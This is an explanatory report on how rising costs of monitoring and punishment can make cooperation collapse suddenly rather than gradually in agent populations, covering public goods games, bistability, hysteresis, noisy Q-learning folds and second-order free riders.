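# When the Cost of Oversight Causes Cooperation to Collapse Suddenly in Agent Systems

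## Oversight costs, cooperation games and what counts as a sharp breakdown

Groups whose members do well by working together, but could each do better by shirking, usually rely on some form of oversight, such as checking work, keeping records or fining cheats. Oversight overhead is the money, effort and time members spend to observe, verify and sanction one another's behaviour. The members, or agents, may be people, firms, simulated players or AI programs. Biologists, economists, physicists and computer scientists have modelled what happens to cooperation as this overhead grows. In some models cooperation declines gradually, while in others it looks healthy until the overhead reaches a critical cost and then collapses suddenly. The critical cost is the level at which the cooperative state disappears or stops being stable.

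*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tests language-model agents in a game where checking costs a coin. Four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room, and each knows the answer to only one puzzle. For each of the other three puzzles, an agent can either rely on the teammates who have endorsed an answer or spend a coin to open the puzzle and solve it independently. An agent that volunteers a wrong password dies, and if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates someone at random. Alongside a scripted teammate who was always right, the four most capable of the six models checked roughly 60–85% less often than versions of themselves with no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3.

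Chen kept the price of a check at one coin. If it rose to two coins, then three, the agents might check a little less at each step, so that a careless teammate got away with slightly more each time. Or they might keep checking at nearly the same rate until the price exceeded what a check was worth to them, and then stop. Careless work would then go unnoticed, careful work would earn nothing extra, and a later price cut might come too late to help.

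As the cost of oversight rises, cooperation could plausibly decline gradually, or it could drop from high to low over a very small rise in cost. This report calls the second pattern a sharp breakdown. Whether agent systems break down this way needs to be tested case by case, with gradual decline as the rival hypothesis throughout.

### Two games and their payoffs

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of cooperation between two agents. Each agent chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation* (Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer, 2026) uses the usual payoffs. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent therefore always gets more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead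 of 0), but if both defect, each gets less than if both had cooperated.

The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each of n agents receives an endowment e and puts some part c of it into a common pool. A multiplier r enlarges the pool, and everyone gets an equal share of the result, contributors or not. Agent i therefore earns

πᵢ = e − cᵢ + (r/n)(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) uses this formula for five-player groups of current language models. The dilemma exists when r is between 1 and n, because each contributed token then returns less than one token to its giver but more than one to the group.

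Suppose five players each start with 20 tokens, and contributions are multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Each token contributed returns 1.6/5 = 0.32 to its giver. If everyone contributes everything, the pool of 100 grows to 160 and each player ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each ends with 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other four contribute everything, the pool of 80 grows to 128 and each share is 25.6, so the defector ends with 45.6. Compared with full contribution, the defector gains 13.6 tokens and the group's total falls by 12.

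### How behaviour spreads

These payoffs describe a single round. To get from there to a rise or fall in cooperation, a model needs a rule for how agents change their ways, and the commonest rule is some form of imitation. In the simulations of Miękisz, Mohamadichamgavi and Łącki (2024), in *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks*, a randomly chosen player compares its own last payoff with its neighbours' and copies whichever strategy earned the most, except that one time in a thousand it does the opposite. Replicator dynamics describe a similar process in a very large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If x is the share of cooperators, and C and D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, then

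dx/dt = x(1 − x)(C − D)

Cooperation grows when cooperators earn more than defectors and shrinks when they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly everyone behaves the same way. In the five-player example, C − D is −13.6 at every value of x, so without oversight, cooperation dies out from any mixed starting point.

Any overhead that falls equally on cooperators and defectors lowers C and D by the same amount, so it cancels out of the difference between them in the equation. It reduces everyone's payoff without changing which behaviour spreads. The effect of oversight on cooperation therefore depends less on the size of the cost than on who bears it and when.

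### Four kinds of overhead

A standing cost is due every round, even when nobody misbehaves, whereas a per-violation cost is due only when someone finds and punishes a violation. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested both arrangements with volunteers in groups of five. Under pool punishment, a player paid €0.50 towards a "police" before learning whether anyone had cheated. Under peer punishment, a player saw the contributions first and then paid €0.50 for each free rider fined. A peer punisher who fined three free riders therefore paid €1.50, and one who found none paid nothing, while a pool punisher paid €0.50 in either case. The €0.50 fee is large for this game, in which each player would earn €1.05 a round if everyone cooperated and there was no punishment.

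Supporting punishment is voluntary under both pool and peer punishment. A player who contributes to the common project but not to punishment is a second-order free rider. Under pool punishment, such a player ends each round €0.50 ahead of those who fund the pool, unless players are also fined for not funding it, as they were in the later rounds of each game in the experiment. Under peer punishment, the advantage disappears once nobody cheats, because punishers with nobody to punish earn the same as other cooperators, as Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*.

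A central authority changes who pays for oversight. In the model by Vaccario and colleagues, a government taxes every agent's income and uses the money to pay bonuses to those it identifies as cooperators. The government pays a standing identification cost for each agent in the population and a mitigation cost for each defector. The mitigation cost behaves like a per-violation cost, but it covers repairing the damage rather than detection. Although defectors pay the tax too, spending on identification still weakens the incentive to cooperate because it leaves less money for bonuses.

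A participation fee is a charge for taking part in an interaction or keeping a link, whether the agent cooperates or defects. It therefore cannot make defection more tempting within a single encounter. Miękisz and colleagues deduct the same fee from both players on every link, and this has an effect only because some players have many more links than others and so pay more in total. Fees can also matter where agents are free to leave.

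Delay is the overhead most easily left out of budgets. A check delays everyone waiting for its result, including agents who never asked for it. In Chen's game, the model that never learned to trust a reliable teammate lost in every scenario where a teammate made mistakes. The penalty for rounds in which nobody volunteered a password accounted for 99% of its deaths, so misplaced trust was rarely the cause.

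### Four things people call a tipping point

According to *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008), the political scientist Morton Grodzins coined "tipping point" in 1957 for the share of non-white residents at which white residents began to leave a neighbourhood. People have since applied the term to fashions, riots and ice sheets. In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) define it generically as a state in which a small change in parameters can significantly change a system's properties, and note that authors often add that the change is abrupt and irreversible. For oversight costs, it helps to separate four cases.

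The simplest sharp breakdown involves one agent and an inequality that stops holding. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system and check the output. For any given level of checking, the worker's gain is proportional to the probability of delegating, so the best choice is to delegate always or never, and it flips when the gain changes sign. The worker's behaviour jumps without a population of agents or any imitation. If conditions return to what they were, the behaviour does too.

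When all agents are identical, their inequalities fail at the same point. This happens in the public goods game in a well-mixed population, where Perc and colleagues place the switch from universal defection to universal cooperation at r equal to the group size. The switch is as sharp as a breakdown can be, but it is reversible. A fleet of copies of one AI model may behave similarly, since the copies would tend to share a breaking point.

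The same game can produce a steep but continuous decline in cooperation when only the pattern of contacts changes. Perc and colleagues describe a version with the same payoffs on a square grid, where each player belongs to overlapping groups of five with its neighbours. Cooperators there survive once r exceeds 3.74 and take over completely only above 5.49. Between those values, cooperators and defectors coexist, and the share of cooperators changes continuously instead of jumping.

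Bistability means that two stable outcomes exist at the same parameters, so that the starting point decides which one the system reaches. The set of starting points that lead to an outcome is its basin of attraction. Punishment can produce bistability because it makes the payoff gap depend on how many agents cooperate. In the model of Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, a defector among punishers loses β and a punisher among defectors pays γ, measured in units of one contribution. If every cooperator also punishes, the gap is

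C − D = r/n − 1 + βx − γ(1 − x)

With r = 4, n = 5, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, this is negative below x = 0.4 and positive above it. A population that starts with 39% cooperators therefore ends with none, while one that starts with 41% ends with only cooperators. Raising γ to 0.4 raises the threshold to 50%. The split arises from feedback, since each additional punisher lowers the payoff from defecting and, by leaving fewer defectors to punish, raises the payoff from punishing. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) cites a proof that, for a broad class of models, two stable states require a positive feedback loop, though having one does not guarantee them.

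Hysteresis means that the outcome depends on the population's history. Cooperation fails at one cost and returns only at a lower one, if it returns at all. In the example just given, even making punishment free (γ = 0) lowers the dividing line only to 25%, so a population that has already collapsed stays collapsed. Hintze and Adami looked for hysteresis by slowly changing the multiplier r rather than the cost of punishment. Cooperation collapsed at about r = 4.15 as r fell, but a defecting population kept defecting well past that value as r rose. They found a weaker hysteresis loop even without punishment, where their theory has no dividing line. Any such loop probably arises partly because the population takes time to adjust to new conditions.

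Three observations separate the cases.

| Case | Raise the cost slowly | Lower it again | Start from high and from low cooperation at one cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's inequality fails | That agent switches at once | It switches back at the same cost | Same result |
| Steep continuous decline | Every intermediate level appears | Cooperation retraces its path | Same result |
| Jump with bistability | Intermediate levels are missing | The return may come at about the same cost, if chance moves the system between states | Two results that persist |
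| Jump with hysteresis | Intermediate levels are missing | The return comes at a clearly lower cost, or never | Two results between the two critical costs |

Bistability and hysteresis usually occur together, but they require different evidence. Paige and colleagues ask for a controlled experiment with different starting points to establish bistability, and for hysteresis they also ask for evidence that the system's path back differs from its path out. A brief shock that leaves the underlying conditions unchanged can reveal a second stable state, but showing hysteresis well requires a sustained change in those conditions, followed by its reversal.

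### How averages hide a jump

Miękisz and colleagues plot cooperation against the link fee as an average of 50 runs. On scale-free networks, where a few players have very many links, the curve drops steeply at a fee of about 0.46. In individual runs, nearly everyone cooperates at a fee of 0.40, while cooperators and defectors coexist at 0.48. At 0.46, a single run swings back and forth between those two states, so the average there is a level of cooperation at which the population spends little time. If, hypothetically, half the runs were at 95% cooperation and half at 45%, the plotted point would be 70% and the curve would look like a slope rather than a jump.

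Pooling data from groups with different critical costs can also make sudden breakdowns look gradual. If a hundred teams of agents each stop cooperating suddenly, but at different costs per check between one and ten coins, the overall cooperation rate declines gradually as the cost rises. Hintze and Adami found that small populations and random changes of strategy also smoothed a transition that their theory predicted would be abrupt.

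It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a histogram with two peaks, many groups cooperating and many not, as proof of bistability. The two peaks can equally come from groups that face different conditions. Ecologists have argued for years over a similar case. Satellite data from tropical regions with intermediate rainfall show dense forest or open savanna but little in between, and Paige and colleagues report that critics attribute the gap to differences in the environment. Researchers who simulate agents are better placed to separate the two explanations, since they can run identical populations at identical costs and vary only the starting state.

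## How a gradual rise in monitoring cost can cause a sudden collapse

In the punishment example built on Hintze and Adami's model, a population ended with only cooperators or with none, depending on which side of a dividing line it started on. Monitoring in that example had no cost when there was nothing to punish. Adding a constant monitoring cost moves the dividing line, but the cooperation rate doesn't show that it has moved.

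### A minimal model

The following model is an illustration, and its round numbers describe no real system. In a large population, a share x of agents contribute to a common project, monitor the others and punish defectors. The rest defect. Cooperating pays better than defecting by

g(x) = bx − c − m − k(1 − x)

Here b is the fine a defector would face if everyone else monitored, so the expected fine is bx when a share x of agents monitors. The net cost of contributing, c, is what an agent puts in minus its own share of what the contribution produces. The standing cost of monitoring is m. The per-violation cost k is what a monitor would spend on punishing if everyone else defected, and this spending falls to k(1 − x) as defectors become rarer.

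As in the earlier example, the gap grows with x, here at the rate b + k. It is zero at the dividing line

x* = (c + m + k)/(b + k)

Full cooperation is stable as long as g(1) = b − c − m is positive, so the critical monitoring cost is m = b − c. With b = 1, c = 0.4 and k = 0.2, it is 0.6.

| Standing cost m | Observed cooperation | Advantage of cooperating when all cooperate | Dividing line x* |
|---|---|---|---|
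| 0 | 100% | 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 100%, no longer stable | 0 | 100% |

Suppose a fault makes 30% of the agents defect for a while. With no standing cost (m = 0), the remaining 70% still earn more than the defectors, and cooperation recovers. At m = 0.3, the same fault leaves the share of cooperators below the dividing line, and cooperation dies out, while at m = 0.6 a single defector is enough to end cooperation.

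Cutting the monitoring cost after the collapse, even to zero, does not restore cooperation. A lone cooperator in a population of defectors bears the costs c, m and k but gains nothing from its monitoring, so at m = 0 it still earns 0.6 less than its neighbours. Cooperation spreads again only if m falls below −0.6, which means subsidising monitors by more than 0.6 a round.

The critical cost does not depend on the per-violation cost, k, because a fully cooperative population has nobody to punish. But k does affect the subsidy needed for recovery, which would be 0.4 if k were 0.

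The model leaves out second-order free riders, who would save m in every round.

### Adding noise

Real agents make mistakes, experiment and misjudge payoffs. The logit rule is a standard way to represent this. An agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)), where g is the payoff gap in favour of cooperating and T measures the noise. At T = 0.1, the agent cooperates 73% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 99.8% of the time when it is 0.6. As T becomes very large, the probability approaches 50% for any gap.

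The population is at rest when the share of cooperators equals the probability that this share induces:

x = 1/(1 + exp(−g(x)/T))

Game theorists call such a state a quantal response equilibrium. Solving for m gives the standing cost at which any given x would be a resting state:

m = (b + k)x − (c + k) − T ln(x/(1 − x))

Start near full cooperation and move down. At first, lower cooperation goes with higher cost, as one would expect. If m then reaches a peak, no state of high cooperation exists at any cost above it. The peak lies where the derivative of m with respect to x is zero, which gives

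(b + k)x(1 − x) = T

At this point, called the fold, the stable state of high cooperation meets the unstable dividing line, and both vanish. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, folds exist only when T is below (b + k)/4, which is 0.3 in the example.

At T = 0.1, cooperation falls slowly as the monitoring cost m rises, from 99.7% when monitoring is free to 97.6% at m = 0.2 and about 94% at m = 0.25. The high-cooperation state disappears at a fold at m = 0.26, where cooperation is still 91%. Just past the fold, the only remaining resting state has about 0.02% cooperators. This low-cooperation state disappears at a second fold, at 9% cooperation and m = −0.26, so cooperation returns only if monitoring is subsidized by about 0.26.

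At T = 0.4 there is no fold, so cooperation declines smoothly as the monitoring cost m rises. It is 80% with a subsidy of 0.2, 50% when monitoring is free and 20% at a cost of 0.2, and it retraces the same path when the cost falls. A smooth decline is not necessarily better, because at m = 0.2 the less noisy population would still be cooperating almost universally.

| Noise T | Cooperation just before collapse | Collapses at m | Returns at m |
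|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| 0.2 | 79% | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 or more | no jump | none | none |

A designer who assumed perfectly consistent agents would estimate the critical cost at 0.6. If the true noise were 0.1, that estimate would be more than twice the actual critical cost.

As T rises towards 0.3, the two folds approach each other and meet at a point called a cusp, where cooperation is 50% and m = 0. Just above T = 0.3, the curve is continuous but very steep. At T = 0.31, raising m from −0.005 to 0.005 lowers cooperation from 59% to 41%. In noisy data, this drop would be hard to tell from a jump.

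The symmetry of the table and the need for a subsidy both depend on the chosen numbers. With a fine of 1.5 and noise of 0.25, cooperation fails at m = 0.41 and returns at m = 0.09, so lowering the monitoring cost far enough would restore it without a subsidy. In the original example at T = 0.1, the per-violation cost k affects recovery more than collapse. Removing it raises the monitoring cost at which cooperation collapses only from 0.26 to 0.28, but reduces the subsidy needed for recovery from 0.26 to 0.08.

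### Feedback against noise

In this model, a jump requires b + k to be more than four times T. The sum b + k measures feedback, which is how strongly the payoff from cooperating depends on how many others cooperate. T is the noise in agents' behavior, or how loosely they respond to payoffs.

T can also represent lasting differences between agents. If every agent responds exactly to its own payoffs, but private costs follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution, the share of cooperators follows the same formula, and the standard deviation of those costs is about 1.8T. Jumps then disappear once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.54, roughly half the fine. Copies of one AI model would probably differ much less than that.

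Physicists reached the same conclusion from a model of magnets. In Michard and Bouchaud's *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, each agent chooses between two options by adding up a personal leaning, an outside influence common to everyone and the pull of other agents' choices. If the pull is weak, average opinion follows the outside influence smoothly. Above a critical strength, proportional to the spread of personal leanings, opinion jumps at one level of the outside influence and jumps back at another. *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (2007) reports a region with several equilibria for very general distributions of individual preferences, so the result does not depend on the logit formula.

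Michard and Bouchaud also looked for signs of this feedback in data. Without imitation, a change in opinion that takes half as long should peak at twice the speed. Near the critical strength of imitation, peak speed should instead vary with duration to the power −2/3. They estimated exponents of about −0.62 for falling birth rates in Europe, −0.71 for the spread of mobile phones and −0.64 for applause dying away in concert halls. Some of the applause stopped abruptly, as the model predicts for strong imitation.

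The applause recordings come close to a controlled experiment, but birth rates have many causes and American crime figures gave no usable result. *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (2012) extends the model to the overnight loss of trust after the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, but it offers more of a unifying explanation than a measurement. None of this evidence involves the cost of oversight. It makes the general mechanism plausible but doesn't establish how large b, k and T are in any real system.

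### Catastrophe theory and Q-learning

Many artificial agents learn from their own rewards instead of copying their neighbours. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and adjusts it after each reward. It then favours the action with the higher estimate, often by the logit rule, in which case T sets its exploration rate. For one population with two actions, a smoothed version of this process is

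dx/dt = x(1 − x)[g(x) − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

The term with g(x) is the replicator equation. The logarithmic term pushes choices towards an even split, more strongly when T is high. The two terms cancel at exactly the resting states of the noisy model, so both models have the same folds.

In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) studied this equation for two agents with two actions each. They used catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how equilibria appear, vanish and change stability as parameters vary smoothly.

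One of the paper's examples is the Stag Hunt. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1.5 if both play safe. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. Mutual cooperation is better for both, but playing safe is risk-dominant because it averages 1.75 against a partner equally likely to do either, while cooperating averages 1.5. If either agent raises its exploration rate far enough and then lowers it to zero, the pair crosses a fold and ends up playing safe, regardless of where it started.

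The loss can be arbitrarily large. Leonardos and Piliouras construct a game in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 2M, for any M, and the risk-dominant outcome gives each agent 2. If both agents start out cooperating with a probability above two-thirds and explore little, they each end with 2M, but enough temporary exploration by just one of them leaves both with 2. In a mirror-image game, exploration produces a gain that is also unlimited.

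Cooperation can collapse suddenly even when each agent learns well on its own. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that, if exploration is counted as valuable in itself, no agent falls more than a fixed amount behind the best single choice in hindsight. But this guarantee takes the other agents' behaviour as given, and the collapse comes from changes in that behaviour.

Cooperation can therefore collapse without any rise in the cost of oversight. In the minimal model with b = 1, defection is risk-dominant whenever m is above zero, because g(½) = −m. At m = 0.1 and T = 0.1, 99.3% of agents cooperate, and m is well below the critical cost of 0.26. If the noise T rises to 0.3, cooperation falls to about 15%. When T returns to 0.1, cooperation falls further, to about 0.1%. A software update that temporarily made agents erratic might have this effect.

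The outcome is harder to predict when agents' interests conflict. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Leonardos and Piliouras found two lines of folds in this game, consistent with a cusp. After a burst of exploration, the players may settle on the other outcome or return to where they began, depending on when and how much each explored.

### Using a fold on purpose

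A temporary disturbance can move a system out of a bad equilibrium as well as a good one. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2010) showed that slowly imposing taxes on players and then slowly removing them can move the players to an equilibrium that is better for all of them.

This works because choices under the logit rule depend only on g/T, the ratio of the payoff gap to the noise. A flat tax at rate τ on all payoffs shrinks the gap to (1 − τ)g, which has the same effect as raising the noise to T/(1 − τ).

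*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2017) gives an example in which two players earn something only if they choose the same option. The first option pays 10 to player 1 and 2 to player 2, while the second pays them 5 and 4. Player 1 starts with a 5% chance of choosing the first option. An 80% tax raises player 1's effective noise from 1 to 5, and at that level only one equilibrium remains. After the tax ends, player 1 chooses the first option 99.7% of the time.

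Once the noise is also gone, the players' joint payoff is 12 instead of 9, but player 2's payoff has halved. Yang and colleagues aim for the highest total payoff, so a change they count as an improvement can leave one player worse off. They prove that temporary changes in noise can steer a two-player, two-option coordination game to its best equilibrium if exactly one of the two coordinated outcomes maximises the total. The method fails when both players have stronger reasons to stick to the other outcome.

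When choices are noisy, funding oversight through a proportional tax can make cooperation collapse. A fixed charge on everyone leaves the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors unchanged, but a proportional tax shrinks it, which has the same effect as adding noise. In the minimal model with noise T = 0.1 and monitoring cost m = 0.1, a 50% tax on net payoffs doubles the effective noise to 0.2. This lowers the critical monitoring cost to 0.08, below the current cost, so cooperation collapses and does not recover when the tax is removed.

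*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to populations stuck with a wasteful technology, such as energy-hungry Bitcoin mining, because everyone else uses it. It uses the same equation as the minimal model, in different units and with the wasteful technology in place of cooperation. A planner taxes both technologies equally until the population passes the fold. In one scenario, the wasteful technology's share drops from 69% to 15% at that point and continues towards zero after the planner removes the tax.

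They also prove that less noise is needed to reach the fold as the wasteful technology becomes more costly. For oversight, this means that every increase in the standing cost reduces the size of the disturbance that cooperation can survive.

A temporary increase in noise can restore cooperation or end it, depending on which behaviour is risk-dominant. With a fine of 1 and m = 0.1, raising the noise level T from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowering it again ended cooperation. With a fine of 1.5 and everything else unchanged, cooperation is risk-dominant, and the same change in T moves a population of defectors to almost full cooperation. A planner who misjudged the fine slightly could therefore end cooperation while trying to restore it.

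Wolpert and colleagues also warn that small disturbances near a fold can change players' behaviour, and that restoring the old conditions does not reverse the change. They suggest that a society may do well to stay away from folds even if that means lower total payoffs. In the minimal model at T = 0.1, cooperation at m = 0.2 recovers from any loss of up to about 21 percentage points. At m = 0.25 the margin is about 9 points, or roughly two agents in a team of twenty. Cooperation is still at 94% there, so the margin has to be estimated from the payoffs or from warning signals other than the cooperation rate.

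### What the proofs assume

The theorems about folds cover only small games. Leonardos and Piliouras classify the equilibria of games with two agents and two actions, Yang and colleagues do the same kind of analysis, and Leonardos and colleagues treat one population of identical agents with two options. These theorems do not cover an oversight system in which agents can also contribute without monitoring, because that gives them a third option.

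The more general results are weaker. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that smooth Q-learning converges in weighted potential games of any size, meaning games in which a single function rises whenever any agent improves its own payoff. Outside that class, they describe the behaviour as unpredictable and found that it depended on how they divided time into steps. For games with very many actions, *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) reports numerical evidence that learning reaches a single resting point above a critical exploration rate and shows varied dynamics below that rate.

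The tax schemes also assume that the planner waits for agents to settle after each change. Leonardos and colleagues prove that their scheme still works with moderate model errors and other forms of feedback, but they leave laboratory and field tests to future work.

A more basic problem is that the smooth equation does not describe ordinary Q-learning. It assumes that agents update their estimates of all actions together, while an ordinary Q-learner updates only the action it has just taken, so its estimates for rarely used actions go out of date. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) compares the two in the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The smooth equation predicts that cooperation settles at about 23% within a few hundred steps. In one run, two ordinary learners that gave future rewards a weight of 0.8 stayed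 close to full cooperation for about two million steps. Cooperation then broke down, and the agents oscillated indefinitely.

The costs stayed constant in that run, and the game has only one equilibrium, so the agents had no second stable state to fall into. An observer could still easily have mistaken the breakdown for a fold. When the agents gave future rewards no weight, they did end up near the predicted point. Earlier work that Goll and colleagues cite found that agents followed the smooth equation closely when they collected 1,000 to 10,000 interactions before each update. The simulations by Leonardos and Piliouras are of this kind, with at least a thousand value updates for each change in behaviour.

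Ordinary Q-learners sometimes change behaviour roughly where the theory predicts. In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026), agents compete for resources by choosing positions along a line. With both three and six learners, the symmetric equilibrium lost stability near the theoretical threshold, but the measured point differed systematically from the threshold for agents that adjust smoothly. For oversight costs, a calculated fold is therefore best treated as a first estimate and checked by running the actual learning algorithm at costs on either side of it.

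## The cost of punishing and the problem of who pays it

The minimal model leaves out second-order free riders, who contribute to the common project but leave the punishing to others. They change both the critical cost and the way cooperation fails. Hintze and Adami's public goods game allows for them by giving each agent separate probabilities of contributing and punishing.

### How many defectors cooperation can survive

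Suppose that cooperators punish with probability p, defectors never punish, and a share y of a large, well-mixed population defects. Each unit contributed returns s = r/n to its giver, so contributing costs 1 − s. With the fine b and the per-violation cost k defined as in the minimal model, a defector expects to pay bp(1 − y) in fines, and a cooperator spends kpy on punishing. Cooperating therefore pays better than defecting by

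C − D = s − 1 + bp − p(b + k)y

Hintze and Adami derive this gap in their own notation. It is positive as long as y stays below

y* = (s − 1 + bp)/(p(b + k))

which is the largest share of defectors that cooperation can survive. With s = 0.8, b = 0.8 and p = 1, that share falls from 60% at k = 0.2 to 37.5% at k = 0.8. Even at k = 8, ten times the fine, cooperation survives if fewer than 7% defect. The per-violation cost k appears only in the denominator, so it can make the basin of the cooperative state very small but can't remove it.

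If every cooperator bore a standing cost m, the numerator would fall by m. At k = 0.2, a standing cost of 0.3 would halve the tolerated share to 30%, and one of 0.6 would reduce it to zero.

In a related model from *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation* (Huang, Chen and Wang, 2018), punishers split the cost of fining each defector. Raising that cost from 0.15 to 0.7 shrank the cooperative basin from 69% of all starting mixtures to about 50%. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026) models two groups that punish only each other's defectors. It also reports bistability, so a population can end in total defection even where cooperation is stable.

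All of this holds p fixed, and p matters a great deal. The next table keeps s = 0.8 and b = 0.8.

| Punishing probability p | Tolerated defectors at k = 0.2 | Tolerated defectors at k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% |

Cooperation becomes unstable at p = 0.25, regardless of the cost of punishing. A per-violation cost can still end cooperation indirectly if it discourages agents from punishing.

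Hintze and Adami tested the theory on populations of 1,024 agents who played in groups of five with random partners. Each update replaced 2% of the agents with offspring of successful ones, and each of an offspring's two probabilities had a 2% chance of mutating to a random value. With b = 0.8 and k = 0.2, the populations ended up defecting at r = 3, cooperating about 70% of the time at r = 4 and almost always cooperating at r = 5. The cost of punishing mattered most when contributions earned little. At r = 3, agents cooperated only if punishing cost nothing and the fine was close to 1. At r = 4.5, they mostly cooperated at every punishing cost from 0 to 1, as long as the fine was above 0.75.

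In other runs, Hintze and Adami fixed p instead of letting it evolve. Cooperation then took hold at about r = 5 − 4p, where the numerator of y* is zero, and the transition became steeper as p rose. This fits the feedback explanation of bistability.

The evidence for lasting bistability is weaker. At r = 4, the populations reached the same long-run average from any starting strategy, so mutations must eventually have carried them across the dividing line. This also suggests that the hysteresis loop arose partly from slow adjustment.

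### How punishers disappear

Suppose everyone contributes and would punish any violation. If punishing has a cost only when a violation occurs, punishers earn as much as second-order free riders, who contribute but don't punish. Neither strategy has an advantage, so the probability of punishing drifts.

In the example above, an agent saves 0.2 by not contributing and risks an expected fine of 0.8p, so defecting becomes profitable once p drifts below 25%. As defectors spread, the remaining punishers give up more of their payoff to punish them and earn less than second-order free riders. Punishers then decline faster, fines become rarer, and defectors eventually replace the cooperators too.

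*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) finds the same sequence in a model of standard strong reciprocators, who both cooperate and punish. Their population drifts towards unconditional cooperation and then collapses into defection. In Huang, Chen and Wang's simulations with 100 agents, cooperators and punishers coexisted for a while before defectors took over permanently.

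During the drift, the cooperation rate stays near 100%. Only the agents' willingness to punish changes, and nobody can observe that unless someone cheats.

Hintze and Adami could see the drift because they could read the agents' genes. Above the critical r, punishing probabilities were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected without selection, and their average never exceeded 50%. They expect returning defectors to revive punishment, so that populations near the critical point alternate between cooperation and defection. This is hard to reconcile with their average payoffs, in which a punisher always earns less than a non-punishing cooperator when defectors are present.

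A 2020 follow-up by Hintze, Staudacher and colleagues, *Inclusive groups can avoid the tragedy of the commons*, found the same drift. Changing the cost of punishing moved the critical point less than changing the fine did. The agents pooled part of their earnings and shared it equally. When they pooled more than half, cooperation appeared with or without punishment.

### Paying for punishment in advance

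Under pool punishment, punishers pay into a common fund every round, whether or not anyone cheats. Second-order free riders avoid this cost, so the punishers' share of the population declines steadily instead of drifting. However, missing payments are easy to detect, so the fund can fine second-order free riders even when nobody cheats. Under peer punishment, cooperators who would never punish are indistinguishable from punishers until someone cheats.

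*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compared peer punishment with pool punishment in well-mixed populations. Pool punishers prevailed over peer punishers only when the punishment fund also fined second-order free riders, a prediction that later laboratory experiments tested.

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, work out how large that second fine must be when a fund needs a quorum of payers before it can fine anyone. Once the quorum is met, the payers split a fixed cost. A population of punishers is stable only if the cost per head is below the fine for not paying into the fund, and also below the fine for defecting minus the contribution that a defector saves. If either condition fails, universal defection is the only stable state.

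The critical standing cost is therefore the smaller of two amounts: the fine on second-order free riders, and the fine for defecting minus the net cost of contributing. Suppose the fine for defecting is 3 and the net cost of contributing is 1. If second-order free riders pay a fine of 0.6, the critical cost is 0.6 per head. If they pay 0.15, it is 0.15, and if they pay nothing, any standing cost is too high. Raising their fine above 2 doesn't raise the critical cost further, because defectors are then the greater threat. The minimal model always uses the second amount, so its critical cost is too high unless the fine on second-order free riders is at least that large.

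When the cost of punishing nears its critical value, the change is hard to see in contribution levels. With a second-order fine of 0.6 and very large groups, punishers facing only second-order free riders must make up more than 50% of the population to keep their share from falling if punishing costs 0.3 per head, and more than 75% if it costs 0.45. A population made up entirely of punishers contributes fully at both costs.

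Contributions can stay high even after the cost of punishing exceeds its critical value. In one of Ishikawa and Fontanari's examples, the fund cost 0.3 per head and the second-order fine was only 0.15. Second-order free riders, who contributed but did not pay into the fund, first became almost the whole population. Too few agents were then paying to sustain the fund, and defectors quickly took over.

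In *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, Perc (2012) found the first of the two conditions on a square grid, where agents interact only with neighbours. Each punisher contributed 1 to the fund, and second-order free riders were fined half as much as defectors, so a punisher's contribution equalled a second-order free rider's fine when defectors were fined 2. When defectors were fined 1.99, second-order free riders eliminated the punishers, and at 2.01 the punishers eliminated them. The two populations still looked alike after 100 steps, but after 10,000 one fund was in deficit and the other in surplus.

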